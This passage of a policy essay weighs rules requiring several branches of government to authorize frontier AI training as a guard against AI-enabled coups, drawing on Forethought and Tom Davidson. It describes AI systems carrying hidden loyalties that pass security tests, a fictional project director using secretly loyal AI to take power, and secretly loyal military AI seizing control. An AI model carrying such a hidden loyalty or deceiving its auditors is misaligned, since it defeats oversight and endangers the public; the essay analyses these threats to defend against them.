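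Requiring several branches to agree would tell other people that the model was coming. Those branches could also make it a condition of approval that the legislature's advisers and the auditor get access to the finished model as soon as the executive does. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later post, notes that an executive order will give parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If those parts are all in the executive branch, this head start is the kind of dangerous advantage described in the threat model.

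Permits could make the concentration worse, however. A large developer can pay for lawyers and wait out delays, while a smaller one may give up. Davidson and his coauthors list lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading project could extend its lead. A high compute threshold and firm deadlines would reduce the burden, but the high threshold would also let more models be trained without a permit, especially once AI can do AI research and get more capability out of the same compute.

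The three risk factors lead to several kinds of coup. The first four in the table use AI-controlled weapons or robots, and the last does not need them. The final column is an inference about what approval by several branches could do.

| Route to power | What the plotter does | What a rule on training could do |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | Gives orders to AI forces built to obey one person | Set conditions for new models, but not existing ones |
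| Hidden loyalty | Calls on a loyalty built into the army's AI | Find it, if auditors can inspect the model and its training |
| Hacking | Takes over or disables the army's AI | Delay or expose the model that makes this possible |
| Secret weapons | Designs and builds a private force with AI workers | Expose a large run, but not a factory |
| Gradual takeover | Uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and legal strategy | Very little, because existing models may be enough |

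The gradual takeover probably needs the least advanced AI, so the rule looks weakest against the danger that could come first.

### When the government is the developer

If the government trained its own models, the project applying for approval and the agency holding one of the three approval keys would both answer to the president. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the project would therefore start with one of the two approvals it needed.

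Forethought's report advises against a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. No outsider would know enough to audit the project, no competitors would push it to share its models, and one flaw could affect every system the government used. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, set in 2030, the director of such a project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into all later systems. The army's drones and tanks pass their security tests despite this loyalty. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director's robots surround the White House.

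Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could run such a project more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority to approve or refuse the training of a large model at each new compute threshold, and the use of finished models for certain kinds of research inside the project. She bases the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations are not binding. The president appoints that board's members, up to five, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

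The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. They would do this before and after the main training run, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each time, a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any staff member could briefly halt a run, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume it. The president, acting alone, could also order an immediate halt.

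This would be a real obstacle for the fictional director, because he could not move to a more powerful model without outside consent. But his own AI would be writing the safety cases, and the staff who could have halted the run would be gone. The proposal's limits on AI's role in the research may matter more here. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to limit how much authority AI can have, and the project to cap how much AI speeds up the work. She reasons that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Such a cap would give the project a reason to keep its human researchers.

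The board would be a much weaker check on the president, who would choose its members and could probably dismiss them. The four-vote rule would help only if the statute counted all five seats, including vacant ones. If it counted only members in office and a president dismissed the two from the other party, the remaining three could satisfy the rule by voting together.

The board's remit is a problem too. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it as far as possible to technical safety, so that a few experts do not end up deciding national strategy. On a strict reading, the board would have no grounds to refuse a model that was technically safe but completely loyal to the president. She leaves the wider risk of concentrated power outside her proposal's scope, although she says it deserves serious consideration and wants the project to plan for an attempted power grab from within.

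Another branch would have to judge whose interests the model serves. The default ban discussed earlier, which only a new law could lift, would give Congress that role for the government's own training runs. Forethought suggests something similar in a footnote, where it says the legislature might approve especially high-stakes decisions in a central project, as well as the appointment and removal of its leaders. Requiring legislative approval for removals would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

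A president might also create a central project without asking Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of goods essential to national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that, read literally, it might allow the government to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she notes this is contested. A concurrence statute should say that the Act gives the president no such power.

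### Soldiers at the data center

A president could use the army to get around the officials whose signatures are required. If soldiers occupied a data center, they could copy the models stored there or force the engineers to work. Chips that check for signatures might still refuse to start a new training run, but they would not stop anyone from copying a finished model and running it elsewhere, so a leader willing to use force may not need to train a new one.

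The reply is that force works only if enough people go along with it, and that a clear rule makes them less likely to do so. Davidson described to AXRP how the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains military coups in his book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so a plotter has to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the coup. One common tactic is to call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest do not know what their colleagues think.

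A rule that every training run needs two keyholders' signatures would make it harder for officials to stay silent. If the president's soldiers seized a data center and started an unsigned run, every officer and judge who heard about it would recognize the breach and expect the others to recognize it too, even if they disagreed about what the constitution means. An engineer who refused to help could point to the missing signatures.

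They would also have time to act. Yoon's martial law lasted six hours, whereas the training run described earlier takes eleven weeks and needs people to keep the machines working. A leader would have to defy the law openly for weeks before getting anything from the new model. The reply is therefore much stronger for a new model than for a finished one, which soldiers could use the same day.

Shared authority also depends on people finding out that the rule was broken. They might not find out about training in a secret government data center unless the auditor or the legislature had staff there. A president could also make it unclear whether the rule had been broken, by claiming an emergency or arguing that the rule was unconstitutional. Officers would then face a legal dispute between politicians, which most would prefer to stay out of.

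Davidson and his coauthors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards. They answer that many leaders might be opportunists, who would consider a coup only if they saw an easy chance. In that case, safeguards could prevent most attempts even if they couldn't stop a determined plotter. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence about how many would-be autocrats are opportunists.

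The reply gets weaker as AI takes over the jobs of the people who might refuse. The public would still learn of the breach, but the leader would not need to persuade robots guarding the data center. The army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of military AI could be enough to seize power if it was secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest was built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction would help whoever moved first, even though designers might consider it the cautious choice.

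AI that refuses unlawful orders could take the officials' place. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, but acknowledges that it is unclear what such a system should do when authorities disagree about what the law is. Joint authorization would help with this in one narrow area. An AI system running a data center could refuse a job that too few keyholders had signed, without having to interpret the constitution. Joint authorization would not help a robot decide whether to obey an order to clear a crowd from the streets.

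The AI would also check for signatures only if someone had trained it to. The reply therefore holds after automation only if other branches have a say in how these systems work before they replace people. Davidson similarly argued that a country that automates its army settles in advance whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody discusses it.

Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that AI might follow the law too rigidly. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a problem and suggested that AI could follow the rulings it predicted the Supreme Court's judges would make if they were acting in good faith. That might still restrain a leader who had packed the court, since AI would not have to follow the judges' actual rulings. But someone would have to decide what good faith means, and a leader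 trying to seize power would want to make that decision.

### Which other safeguards it would help

Davidson and his coauthors prefer several developers to one. He told AXRP that a carefully designed central project might be safer than the current situation, in which very little constrains the companies or the executive, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still. Two companies could provide much of the benefit. If they developed their AI separately, each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Joint authorization would help keep both companies in business, because the president alone could not block one company's runs and leave the other with a monopoly.

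Audits for hidden loyalties depend on joint authorization more than the other safeguards do, because developers can refuse to show an outside auditor their training data and code. A keyholder could refuse to sign the permit until the auditor had seen them. Joint authorization depends just as much on the audits, since without them the keyholders would be relying on a description of the model provided by the people they were supposed to check.

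Sharing access to capable AI would also make the keyholders better at their job. A court or legislature that relies on the executive's AI to analyze an application is not giving an independent opinion. Forethought proposes sharing AI that is good at strategy widely, giving hacking tools first to the people defending critical systems, and keeping military AI under the supervision of several government bodies. A permit could require a developer to follow such a plan. Sharing access would put more people in a position to leak a model's secrets, which is a serious drawback for the most dangerous capabilities.

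Rules on how governments use AI would cover cases that joint authorization misses. According to Forethought, the only US rule governing autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive, which the department could withdraw at any time, and no rules deal specifically with general-purpose AI in the military. The post suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorize its use. The 2025 report goes further, proposing that more people be required to approve larger changes to a robot force's objectives and that a court possibly be able to veto unlawful orders. These proposals apply the concurrence principle to the use of AI instead of its training, so they would cover models that already exist.

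A rule on how AI is used would do more to prevent a coup than a rule on training it. It would also be easier to pass, because Congress could add it to the defense and intelligence bills it has to approve every year. The main argument against it is that extra approvals could slow the military's adoption of AI while rivals move ahead. Forethought takes this concern seriously and favors safeguards that reduce military capability only slightly. Requiring several approvals to send robots against a country's own citizens should be one such safeguard, since it would not slow the army's response to a foreign attack.
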